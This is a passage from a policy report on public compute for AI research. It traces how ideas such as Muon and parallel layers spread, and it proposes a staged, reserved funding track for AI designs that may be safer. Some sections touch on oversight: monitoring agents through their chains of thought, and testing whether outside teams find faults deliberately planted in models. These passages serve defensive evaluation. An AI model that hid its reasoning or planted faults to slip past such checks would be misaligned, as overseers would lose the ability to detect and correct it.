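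A transformer layer normally compares tokens and then processes each one separately, but GPT-J did both at once, which allows a chip to combine some of the work. Google researchers adopted this design in 2022 for PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, and credited Wang and Komatsuzaki. They reported that it made training about 15% faster at large scale. In their tests, it slightly reduced quality at eight billion parameters but not at 62 billion, so a company that had tested only the smaller model might have rejected it.

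GPT-J shows that a design change can move from a model trained on donated compute to a company's largest model within about a year. But this change was small, easy to undo and aimed only at speed. Google also lends TPUs partly so that researchers learn to use them, and it was well placed to notice a technique that suited its chips.

Marin uses the same programme on a larger scale. Percy Liang and colleagues at Stanford launched the project in May 2025 to develop models entirely in public, including the experiments that fail. Researchers state what each experiment will test before they run it, and anyone can follow the results. Marin's first model has eight billion parameters and was trained on 12.7 trillion tokens, which takes about 420,000 H100-hours. It scored higher than Meta's Llama 3.1 model of the same size on 14 of 19 standard tests.

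The model's architecture was much like Llama's, so training it did not test an alternative design. The public record of experiments may matter more than the model, because outsiders can see which settings the team tried and how well each worked. A researcher with a new design could use that information to build a fair comparison without repeating the whole search.

### Muon, from a 25-minute test to a trillion parameters

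Some ideas need no grant of compute at all. Muon is an optimiser that Keller Jordan and several collaborators developed in 2024. Most language models at the time used AdamW, which adjusts each weight separately. Muon treats the weights in a matrix as a group. It takes a running average of the recommended changes, M, and breaks it into directions and strengths:

M = U × S × Vᵀ

U and V contain the directions and S the strength of each. Muon then drops S and uses U × Vᵀ as the update. Directions with strengths of 10 and 0.1 both end up with a strength of 1, so the model also learns from weak directions that would otherwise have had little effect on the update. Calculating U and V exactly would be slow, but Muon gets a good enough approximation with a few matrix multiplications, which GPUs do very quickly. Sara Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for this kind of advantage, where a method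 succeeds partly because it suits the available hardware.

Jordan tested the Muon optimiser in a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. In October 2024, Muon cut the record from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes on eight H100s, or 3.3 GPU-hours. Anyone could check the result for a few dollars, and rivals had good reason to tune the old optimiser well. OpenAI hired Jordan soon afterwards.

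The Chinese company Moonshot AI then paid to make Muon work in larger models. According to *MuonAll* (2025), Moonshot's researchers added AdamW's method of gradually shrinking the weights and adjusted the size of the updates for different matrices. They then trained a model called Moonlight on 5.7 trillion tokens. Moonlight is a mixture-of-experts model that has 16 billion parameters and uses about three billion for each token, so this training takes about 10^23 FLOP, or 71,000 H100-hours.

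Others doubted that Muon would work at the largest scale. *Dion* (2025), which presents a rival method, estimates that with existing software Muon would add about 24 seconds to each training step for a model like Meta's Llama 3 405B, or 278 days over the million steps of that run. The estimate assumed an ordinary model with very large matrices and many chips repeating the same calculations. In July 2025 Moonshot released Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters but divides them among many small experts. Moonshot trained it with a version of Muon on 15.5 trillion tokens, which took about 600,000 times as much computing as Jordan's record run.

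Muon has since spread to smaller projects. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which presents a set of open Portuguese models, compared it with AdamW on 25 billion tokens before adopting it. The size of the gradients varied much less from step to step with Muon. The team could use Muon for most of the weights and keep AdamW for the rest, so the switch carried little risk. In October 2026, *Memory-Efficient Subspace Optimization with Residual Correction* (2026) described Muon as outperforming AdamW in language-model training.

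Researchers still disagree about how large Muon's advantage is. Moonshot estimated that Muon needs about half as much compute as AdamW. Kaiyue Wen and colleagues at Stanford, who worked with the Marin team, tuned both optimizers much more carefully in 2025. They found that Muon and similar methods were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 100 million parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) offers a possible reason for some of the disagreement. In small experiments, Muon made rapid progress early in training and then slowed down, so its lead depends on when the test ends. Even a 10% saving would be worth $100 million to $200 million on a 2026 frontier run, so a company has good reason to switch if the advantage lasts at that scale.

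### Evidence on the effect of compute access

Neither these histories nor the survey of British users can show what researchers would have done without the compute. No published study seems to have compared researchers who were granted compute for AI with applicants who narrowly missed out.

Comparing people who have compute with people who don't is misleading, because they differ in other ways. Allen and Taufer describe how universities with more resources can offer staff to help write proposals, contributions to a project's costs and time away from teaching. Their researchers win more grants, which then make the university stronger in the next competition. Suppose that researchers who win compute go from 4.5 papers a year to 6, while those who lose go from 3 to 3.5. The winners now publish 2.5 more papers a year, but they were already ahead by 1.5, so at most one paper is due to the award.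 (The figures are invented.)

Hao and colleagues compared accepted and rejected submissions to ICLR, the only conference in their study that publishes the papers it rejects. Rejected papers used fewer GPUs on average, but the two groups overlapped almost completely in GPU use. Rejected papers also had smaller teams, which may explain part of the difference. The comparison leaves out experiments that researchers never started because they had no machine to run them on, and these may be the majority of experiments on new architectures.

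In 2015, Amy Apon and colleagues studied whether American universities with their own high-performance computers produced research more efficiently. They found a benefit in chemistry, physics, civil engineering and evolutionary biology, but not in computer science. The data predate large language models, and most computer scientists then had little use for such a machine, so the result probably has little bearing on AI today. But it does show that more compute helps a field only once the field is ready to use it.

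Research on grants of money shows how a better study could work. *The Impact of Research Funding on Knowledge Creation and Dissemination* (2020) compared successful and unsuccessful applicants to the Swiss National Science Foundation. Several statistical methods gave a similar result, that a grant led to about one additional article in each of the following three years. Citations also rose, so the extra articles were not all minor. Compute might have a larger effect, because some experiments are impossible without it, or a smaller one, because it doesn't cover salaries.

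A similar study could measure papers and citations, but adoption would be hard to measure because it is rare. If one in 100 funded projects led to an idea that companies used, compared with one in 200 unfunded projects, researchers would need about 4,700 projects in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. NAIRR had supported only about 800 projects in almost three years. For the question of which designs prevail, case histories will probably remain the main evidence for a long time.

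### What the adopted ideas have in common

The table compares the runs that first took each idea well beyond small tests. The hours are estimates for H100s at 40% of peak speed, except for Waleffe's hybrid model, which ran at 29.9%.

| Idea | Run | H100-hours | Who supplied the compute | What companies gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel layers | GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 10,000 | Google's TPU Research Cloud | faster training |
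| Muon | Moonlight, 16 billion parameters | 71,000 | Moonshot AI | less compute for the same loss |
| Looping | Geiping and colleagues' model, 3.5 billion parameters | 106,000 | US Department of Energy | more ability from the same number of parameters |
| Hybrid layers | Waleffe's comparison, 8 billion parameters | about 400,000 | Nvidia | faster text generation |

Outside researchers contributed to all four ideas, but companies paid for two of the runs and donated the compute for a third. All four runs would fit within the largest awards Britain and the United States have offered, so public programmes are large enough for this stage, at least for designs about as efficient as a transformer.

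Each idea also let companies keep most of their existing systems. Muon replaces one part of the training software, and looping reuses ordinary transformer layers. Nvidia's hybrids kept a few attention layers, though Mamba's inventors had shown that a model could do without them. Companies also used the mildest version of looping, with two passes instead of the 32 that Geiping and colleagues had used. A design that works only if a company adopts all of it, as Scientist AI might, is much harder to get adopted.

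These are all success stories, so they can't show how often granted compute leads to adoption. Many other ideas presumably went nowhere, and a company that tried one and dropped it would have no reason to announce it. Companies also publish less about their newest models than they used to, so they may be using some outside ideas without disclosing it.

None of the four spread because it made models safer. The closest to an exception is direct preference optimisation (DPO), a training method that Stanford researchers introduced in 2023. Developers often train language models on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. The standard method first trained a separate model to predict those judgments and then used reinforcement learning. DPO trains the language model directly on the judgments, without that separate model. The researchers tested it on models of up to six billion parameters,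 including GPT-J, so donated compute helped here too.

Meta used DPO for Llama 3, and Nvidia used it for some of the experimental models in *Nemotron-H*. DPO trains models to do what people want, so it counts as alignment research in a broad sense. But Meta said it chose DPO because it took less compute than the alternative and gave better results, especially at following instructions. DPO reduced the compute needed for a form of alignment, which is how a lower alignment tax is supposed to work, but it did so for a property that customers already wanted. There is no comparable demand for models that are easier to inspect.

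Safety concerns have somewhat limited what companies adopt. If OpenAI's account of Astra is accurate, the company gave up some of the possible benefit of looping so that people could still follow the model's reasoning. It had a practical reason, since it relies on chains of thought to monitor its own agents. Companies may be more willing to protect a safety method they already use than to adopt a new design to support one they don't use.

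## How a compute programme aimed at safer designs would work

Public machines are large enough for most experiments on new designs, but the national programmes don't reserve computing time for designs that might be easier to make safe. Several published proposals would change who gets public compute, how much is available, or what users must do in return. Most aim to help academics, science or national industries, but a programme for safer designs could borrow from all of them.

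### What existing proposals would change

Around 2022, while the US government was still planning NAIRR, Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane argued in *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models* that it should offer researchers trained models as well as chips. NAIRR would host some models itself and connect researchers to others hosted by companies, and researchers could spend their compute budgets on either. Studying a trained model takes very little computing. They estimated that a paper on anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3 cost under $100. About $9.5 million, roughly the price of training one large model at the time, could have given every AI doctoral student in the United States five times the cost of that paper.

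This is an efficient way to spread research, but it would draw more researchers toward existing designs. *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026), a study of how funding shapes the use of AI in science, also warns that subsidised access to companies' models brings in more users but makes them more dependent on those companies. A different part of the GovAI proposal would help new designs more. Anderljung and colleagues wanted NAIRR to host the models that academics train on it, with tighter limits on access to those that people could easily misuse. Someone who had trained a new kind of model could put it on the platform, and safety researchers elsewhere could test it without paying to train their own.

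In *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*, Nagar and Eaves (2025) focus more on the amount of compute. They treat compute as an input to public goods, which anyone can use without leaving less for others. A university that discovers something useful to everyone earns little from it, so it can't pay for chips the way a company can. They conclude that the United States should move from pilots to national build-outs. NAIRR's planners had estimated the full cost at $2.6 billion over six years, according to Hyperdimensional's *The Case for Public AI Infrastructure*.

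The public-goods argument fits safety research well, since any company can use a published safety method. But the argument applies equally to every other science, and without new rules the extra compute would probably go to the same people as before. Allen and Taufer report that from 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive American universities made up about 71% of the users of national computing resources and used about three-quarters of the computing time.

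In their study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Davies and Vipra focus on the terms of access. They want independent bodies, with members from universities, civil society and smaller companies, to manage public compute under published criteria. Users might have to publish their findings, share their models and carry out safety tests, provided these conditions don't deter good research. Davies and Vipra also suggest setting aside part of each facility to try out hardware from smaller firms, which could help designs that run badly on GPUs. The testing requirement would apply to whatever researchers built, but it wouldn't give them a reason to build something safer.

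*Just Compute*, a post on an effective altruism forum, proposes a charity that would raise billions of dollars, buy chips and lend them to academics and non-profits for work such as AI safety. In the comments, one reader asked why researchers wouldn't rather have cash. Another replied that chips could be a good investment, because if AI systems learn to do valuable research by themselves, GPU time will become much more valuable and a grant in dollars will buy less of it. The proposer conceded that running a data centre would probably involve too much overhead.

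According to the post, the charity would also slow down the leading companies by using chips they would otherwise have bought, but the effect would be tiny. If chips, buildings and electricity cost $30,000 per H100's worth of computing power, a billion dollars would buy about 33,000 H100s' worth. At the growth rate Stanford HAI estimates, the world adds that much in less than a day.

### A shared international laboratory

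The most expensive proposals would create a new institution, often called a "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory. Juijn, Pataki and colleagues argue in *CERN for AI*, their 2024 plan for the European Union, that private companies mostly copy one another's approach, which is unlikely to lead to AI people can trust. The laboratory they propose would run three to ten programmes on neglected approaches, such as systems with mathematical safety guarantees and systems that combine neural networks with formal logic.

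They put the cost at €31.5 billion over three years, mainly for 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 units and the buildings to house them. Each unit contains two Blackwell GPUs. If a Blackwell counts as 2.5 H100s, the laboratory would have the equivalent of a million H100s. The plan assumes that the chips are busy 80% of the time, which gives:

1,000,000 × 8,760 hours × 3 years × 0.8 ≈ 21 billion H100-hours

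€31.5 billion ÷ 21 billion hours ≈ €1.50 per H100-hour

That is near the bottom of the current rental range, and it includes €4.5 billion for staff. Using every chip for one run, the laboratory could train a model the size of a 2026 frontier model in about a month. If it split the chips among five campuses, as the plan allows, a single campus would need about five months.

A later blueprint, the International Center for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*, would give the laboratory's programme directors wide freedom to choose partners and spend money. It would count the laboratory as a success even if only about a tenth of its programmes met their goals. National competitions for compute rarely tolerate that much failure. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that a partnership of countries outside the two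 AI superpowers could produce frontier models. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, who also favours a CERN for AI, is more cautious, saying in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that the main obstacle is that nobody has a detailed plan that fits the interests of companies and governments.

Europe has a smaller version, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. They will combine public compute with private investment to create a research laboratory, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports that private partners have promised €800 million over five years. The laboratory should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on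 AI frontier research lab*.

Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an AI-written summary of a French news article, reports that EFAI will have 100 million GPU-hours of compute a year and that the laboratory will study new architectures. If these are H100-class chips, EFAI will have about twice Isambard-AI's yearly supply. The summary's example of a new architecture is a model of the physical world, a kind of design that private investors already fund. EFAI will have ample compute to compare safer designs as well, if its directors choose to.

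### A staged budget

A programme that tests many ideas at small scale and gives more compute to the best ones needs much less compute overall than a CERN for AI. The illustrative budget in the table uses the run sizes and rental prices from the earlier cost estimates, with H100s running at 40% of peak speed.

| Stage | Designs | Runs per design | FLOP per run | Total GPU-hours | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
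| 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 100 | 100 | 1.2 × 10^20 | 850,000 | $1.3–$2.6 million |
| 8 billion parameters, 160 billion tokens | 10 | 5 | 7.7 × 10^21 | 270,000 | $0.4–$0.8 million |
| 8 billion parameters, 3.5 trillion tokens | 3 | 1 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 360,000 | $0.5–$1.1 million |
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 1 | 1 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 4.4 million | $6.6–$13 million |
| Whole programme | | | 8.4 × 10^24 in total | 5.9 million | $9–$18 million |

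The programme would use about an eighth of Isambard-AI's yearly capacity, three-quarters of it for the last run. In the first stage, each design would get 8,500 GPU-hours, about as much as ArchSpace's most thorough comparison of small models used. Testing all 100 designs at that level would cost less than the largest grant in Schmidt Sciences' 2026 call.

The total depends much more on some assumptions than on others:

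| Change to the budget | GPU-hours | Rental cost | Share of Isambard-AI's year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9 million | $9–$18 million | 12% |
| Stop before the 70-billion-parameter run | 1.5 million | $2–$4 million | 3% |
| Start with 300 designs instead of 100 | 7.6 million | $11–$23 million | 16% |
| Train a matching transformer in each of the last two stages | 10.4 million | $16–$31 million | 22% |
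| Chips reach only 15% of peak speed | 15.7 million | $24–$47 million | 33% |
| Every design needs 10 times as much compute as a transformer | 59 million | $90–$180 million | 123% |
| Every design needs 100 times as much | 590 million | $0.9–$1.8 billion | 12 years' supply |

Tripling the number of designs adds less than a third to the cost, so there is little reason to be selective at the start. Training efficiency affects the cost much more. With a hundredfold overhead, the low end for weight-sparse transformers, the programme would need almost as much compute as a 2026 frontier run. Such designs should probably stay in the first stage until somebody finds a way to train them with less compute.

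Whether the public should pay for the last run is debatable. That run is probably the only one large enough for tests of long tasks and reinforcement learning, but companies may pay for it themselves if the design is also cheaper or more capable. A sensible rule would be for the public to pay only when the smaller models show a clear safety advantage and no company will share the cost.

One 2026 frontier run uses as much compute as 119 of these complete programmes, and about 160 times as much as the programme's largest run. The frontier run would take Isambard-AI almost 15 years. The predictions that Wang and colleagues checked on ArchSpace covered only a tenfold increase in compute, so a company interested in the public results would still have to train several models of intermediate size before attempting a frontier run.

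The table also leaves out staff costs. If each of the 100 designs needs two researchers for a year at $100,000 each, the first stage costs $20 million in salaries and at most $2.6 million in compute. Juijn and colleagues budget €500,000 (about $570,000) a year for the average employee of their laboratory. Ten engineers at that rate would add $17 million over three years. The total is then $46 million to $55 million, of which compute is a third or less.

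### A reserved track

Safer designs do badly in open competitions because reviewers want results that will help science or the economy soon. The simplest remedy is a separate competition with its own share of the machine. The International Center for Future Generations recommends that its proposed laboratory commit at least 25% of compute and staff spending to fundamental research on making AI reliable and understandable, because resources would otherwise shift toward projects with faster results. The staged programme needs a smaller share, as 3% of one year's capacity on Isambard-AI would cover everything except the last run.

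Applicants would have to say which safety property their design should improve, why they expect it to, and what result would show they were wrong. They might claim, for example, that an outside team can find a planted fault in their model more often than in a transformer of equal ability. Claiming only that the design is "more interpretable" would be too vague. Many teams could make a specific claim after a few weeks of small experiments, so the programme wouldn't need to demand a record of large training runs, as NAIRR's reviewers tend to.

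The programme should award funding for researchers together with compute. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) recommends including computing allocations in research grants. A team would then need to win one competition instead of two. If the competitions are separate and their decisions are independent, a project with a 30% chance in each has only a 9% chance of getting both the grant and the compute.

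### Large blocks of time

Small and large runs need different kinds of access. A one-billion-parameter run in the first stage takes about 11 hours on eight GPUs, so an operator can fit thousands of them into gaps between other jobs. The second and third stages need reservations. Training an eight-billion-parameter model on 3.5 trillion tokens takes about five days on 1,024 GPUs, which already exceeds TACC's 48-hour limit for a single job.

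The last run would occupy all of Isambard-AI for 34 days, or half of it for more than two months. An ordinary queue can't provide that, so the operator would have to schedule the run months ahead and tell other users to expect delays. In return, the team should have to show that its software can recover from faults, because losing one day on the full machine wastes 130,000 GPU-hours, more than a whole run in the third stage.

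### Gates between stages

At the end of each stage the programme has to decide which designs continue. These decision points, or gates, matter because any test makes mistakes. Suppose that five of the 100 designs are really better. A test that passes 80% of the good designs and 5% of the others would let through:

5 × 0.80 = 4 good designs

95 × 0.05 ≈ 5 others

Fewer than half of the designs that pass would be good, even though the test is fairly accurate. If a second test had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about three good designs would pass and almost all the others would fail. The numbers of designs in the staged budget roughly follow this pattern.

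The two tests' errors may be related. If a design looks better than it is in small models for some reason that still applies at eight billion parameters, it will pass both tests. The first test could also wrongly reject a design that works well only at larger scale. Selection should therefore depend on how quickly a design's disadvantage shrinks as models grow, as well as on its score at the largest size tested. The programme could reserve two of the ten places in the second stage for designs that failed the small test but whose disadvantage was shrinking.

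Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds risky projects, is a useful model. According to the International Center for Future Generations, its programme directors spend three months defending their plans before agency leaders and independent experts. They must set out a strategy, the resources they need, measures of success and dates for reviews. Once the agency approves a programme, its director can hire, buy and change course with few further permissions. In a compute programme run this way, funders would make hard decisions at approval and at each review, and directors would have considerable freedom in between.

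### Safety measures agreed in advance

Researchers who choose their safety test after seeing the results can usually find one that favours their design. The programme should fix the tests before the first run and have someone other than the inventors carry them out. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), a proposed research competition, works in a similar way on a small scale. Each team can request up to 10,000 H200 GPU-hours, and the organisers evaluate every official entry on their own machines.

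The tests also need enough copies of each model to distinguish a real advantage from chance. Suppose researchers train a different bad habit into each of ten copies of a new model and ten copies of a transformer, and an outside team finds the habit in eight copies of the new model and four of the transformer. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 17% of the time. With 20 copies of each and the same success rates, the figure falls to about 2%. The larger test needs little extra compute because researchers can make the copies by briefly retraining one finished model of each design.

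The right test depends on the design. Testing with planted habits, for example, suits a model with readable concepts better than it suits Scientist AI. But every design should go through a few common tests, including one of whether people can still monitor its reasoning, which was the main worry about looped models.

As a precaution, the same agreement should specify, before a large run, which results would make the programme and the researchers stop and who may download the finished model. The blueprint for a CERN for AI would place the most sensitive work with secure in-house teams and leave the rest to open networks of universities. That division would suit a staged programme, with open early stages and tighter rules for the most capable models.

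### Whether compute is the scarcest input

Critics can fairly say that more chips won't help researchers who lack engineers, data or access to good models. Anderljung and colleagues note that academics and students often lack the engineering skills to run large models. *Open Science, Closed Models* found that papers with industry co-authors were more likely to extend AI models, even after controlling for funding and compute. This suggests that people from companies bring practical knowledge that money and hardware don't replace. But company researchers may prefer such projects, so the study doesn't show how much of the link comes from their knowledge.

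The programme could address this by paying for the missing inputs too. A central team could maintain the training software, a well-tuned transformer for comparison and a shared set of training data, so that 100 teams wouldn't each have to build their own. Permanent staff also keep software working after a project ends. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences* reports that academic software and models often stop working when the people who made them leave. Some designs also need special data, such as the rewritten text for Scientist AI.

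Access to companies' models matters less here than in most safety research because the participants build their own, but they would still benefit from knowing what companies have tried. According to Hyperdimensional's essay, the top laboratories have already tried most of the ideas academics work on, often at a larger scale. If so, many of the 100 designs would already have failed at a company. But a company that drops a design because it costs too much has no need to find out whether it would have been safer. A public programme could ask companies to disclose in confidence which ideas had failed and why, though they might well refuse.

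AI agents now do much of the coding in AI research, so a growing share of experiments is limited more by compute than by programmers' time. Suppose an experiment takes 20 days of programming and five days on a cluster. If agents cut the programming to four days, the experiment takes nine days instead of 25. The same team can then run 2.8 times as many experiments a year, but only if it has 2.8 times as many GPU-hours.

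This strengthens the case for granting compute and supports the argument in the *Just Compute* discussion for buying GPU-hours early, but it helps companies at least as much, because they have far more chips for their agents to use. The engineering team will still matter for the largest runs, where a mistake can waste a month of a national machine's time.

### Slow procurement

Governments often take years to decide on, buy and install a supercomputer. Juijn and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a European laboratory would need 200,000 GB200 units to compete by 2026. At the end of 2026, Europe has announced a laboratory with about as much compute as 11,400 GPUs running all year, but it hasn't opened. The EU's plan for seven AI "gigafactories", each with at least 100,000 advanced chips, had only reached the bidding stage in July (McNeil, 2026, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*).

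If the compute used in frontier training runs keeps growing fivefold a year, a two-year delay will shrink the programme's largest run from 1/160 of a frontier run to about 1/4,000, which will make its results less convincing to companies.

Slow procurement is a good reason to start with existing machines and let governments add their own hardware later. A programme that needs six million GPU-hours can reserve time on existing supercomputers or rent it, and start within months. Davies and Vipra suggest ten-year budgets with flexible choices of equipment. They cite ARCHER2, a British supercomputer with only ordinary processors, which became less suitable as AI grew more important. They also note that the partial cancellation of Britain's compute plans damaged confidence, even though the government soon renewed its commitment. Protecting a long-running reserved track from such reversals would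 cost little, and researchers would have little reason to begin a three-year project if the track could be cut in the next budget.

### Faster AI and free help for companies

A public programme might discover a more efficient design that is no safer. Companies would adopt it, and AI would advance faster without becoming easier to control. This is a serious objection because the programme would look for ideas that companies have missed. The risk is somewhat smaller because the programme would use less than 1% of the compute in a single frontier run, but small experiments have produced important improvements before, such as Muon.

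The gates can reduce this risk. A design that improves only efficiency shouldn't advance, because companies will pay for that research themselves. Designs that improve both efficiency and safety are harder to decide on. Refusing to fund them would rule out the designs companies are most likely to adopt. The programme would have to judge whether the safety benefit is worth the acceleration, and it should do so before it publishes a method, since nobody can withdraw the method afterwards.

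Companies could also benefit at public expense, but if they use a safer design for free, the programme has succeeded. The problem is companies influencing what the programme studies. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the organisations that control compute also control what people build and evaluate.

A recent British example shows how this can happen without bad intent. In October 2026 Nvidia promised $250 million of compute over five years for research on the safety and security of AI agents. *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research* (Dina, 2026) reports that researchers will get access through Nvidia's cloud partners, and that the two sides had not yet signed any contracts. The work will use Nvidia's software and cover secure agents, the security of open models and defences against threats. Part of the compute will go to BOLD and SOFAIR, the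 new laboratories led by Oxford and UCL.

The donation is worth $50 million a year, more than enough to pay for all the compute in the staged programme. Safety researchers would be foolish to refuse it. But its research topics are about protecting today's agents, and Nvidia has an obvious interest in designs that run on its chips and use its tools. A public programme could accept such donations and still follow Davies and Vipra's advice by keeping donors off the body that chooses projects.

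### Getting a safer design into use

A programme could do all of this well and still produce a safer design that nobody uses. Juijn and colleagues acknowledge that in a market where the best product wins most of the customers, a slightly worse model may get almost no use. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a post on an AI safety forum, argues that a shared laboratory would stay two or three generations behind companies unless they pause, and that the problem is a lack of enforcement, not a lack of research.

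The objection is largely right about designs that cost more. In the earlier illustration, a company lost $50 million by adopting a safer design that cost an extra $100 million. More research could close that gap by halving the extra cost. A government could also close it by buying AI for courts, hospitals and defence only from suppliers that met an inspection standard. A supplier might then earn an extra $50 million from those contracts and adopt the design for commercial reasons. This works best when one model serves both public and private customers. Otherwise, the company could build a small safe model for the government and leave its other models unchanged.

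Regulation would apply to every company in a market, so none could win customers by avoiding the extra cost. Companies elsewhere could still undercut them. The Future of Life Institute describes a proposal by Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, to address this. A CERN for AI would carry out all frontier training, and an international agency would let countries import large numbers of chips only if they accepted verifiable rules on safe computing. That would remove most of the adoption problem, but governments have not come close to the international agreement it needs.

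A regulator can't reasonably require a safer design until someone has shown that it works in a capable model. Companies have little incentive to produce that evidence against their own products, but researchers with public compute can. Any resulting rule should specify a result rather than an architecture, because governments can lock in a poor technology, as early military orders did with nuclear reactors. For example, a rule could require that outside inspectors find at least 80% of the faults planted in copies of a model. A company could meet that standard with a new design or by making its transformers easier to inspect.
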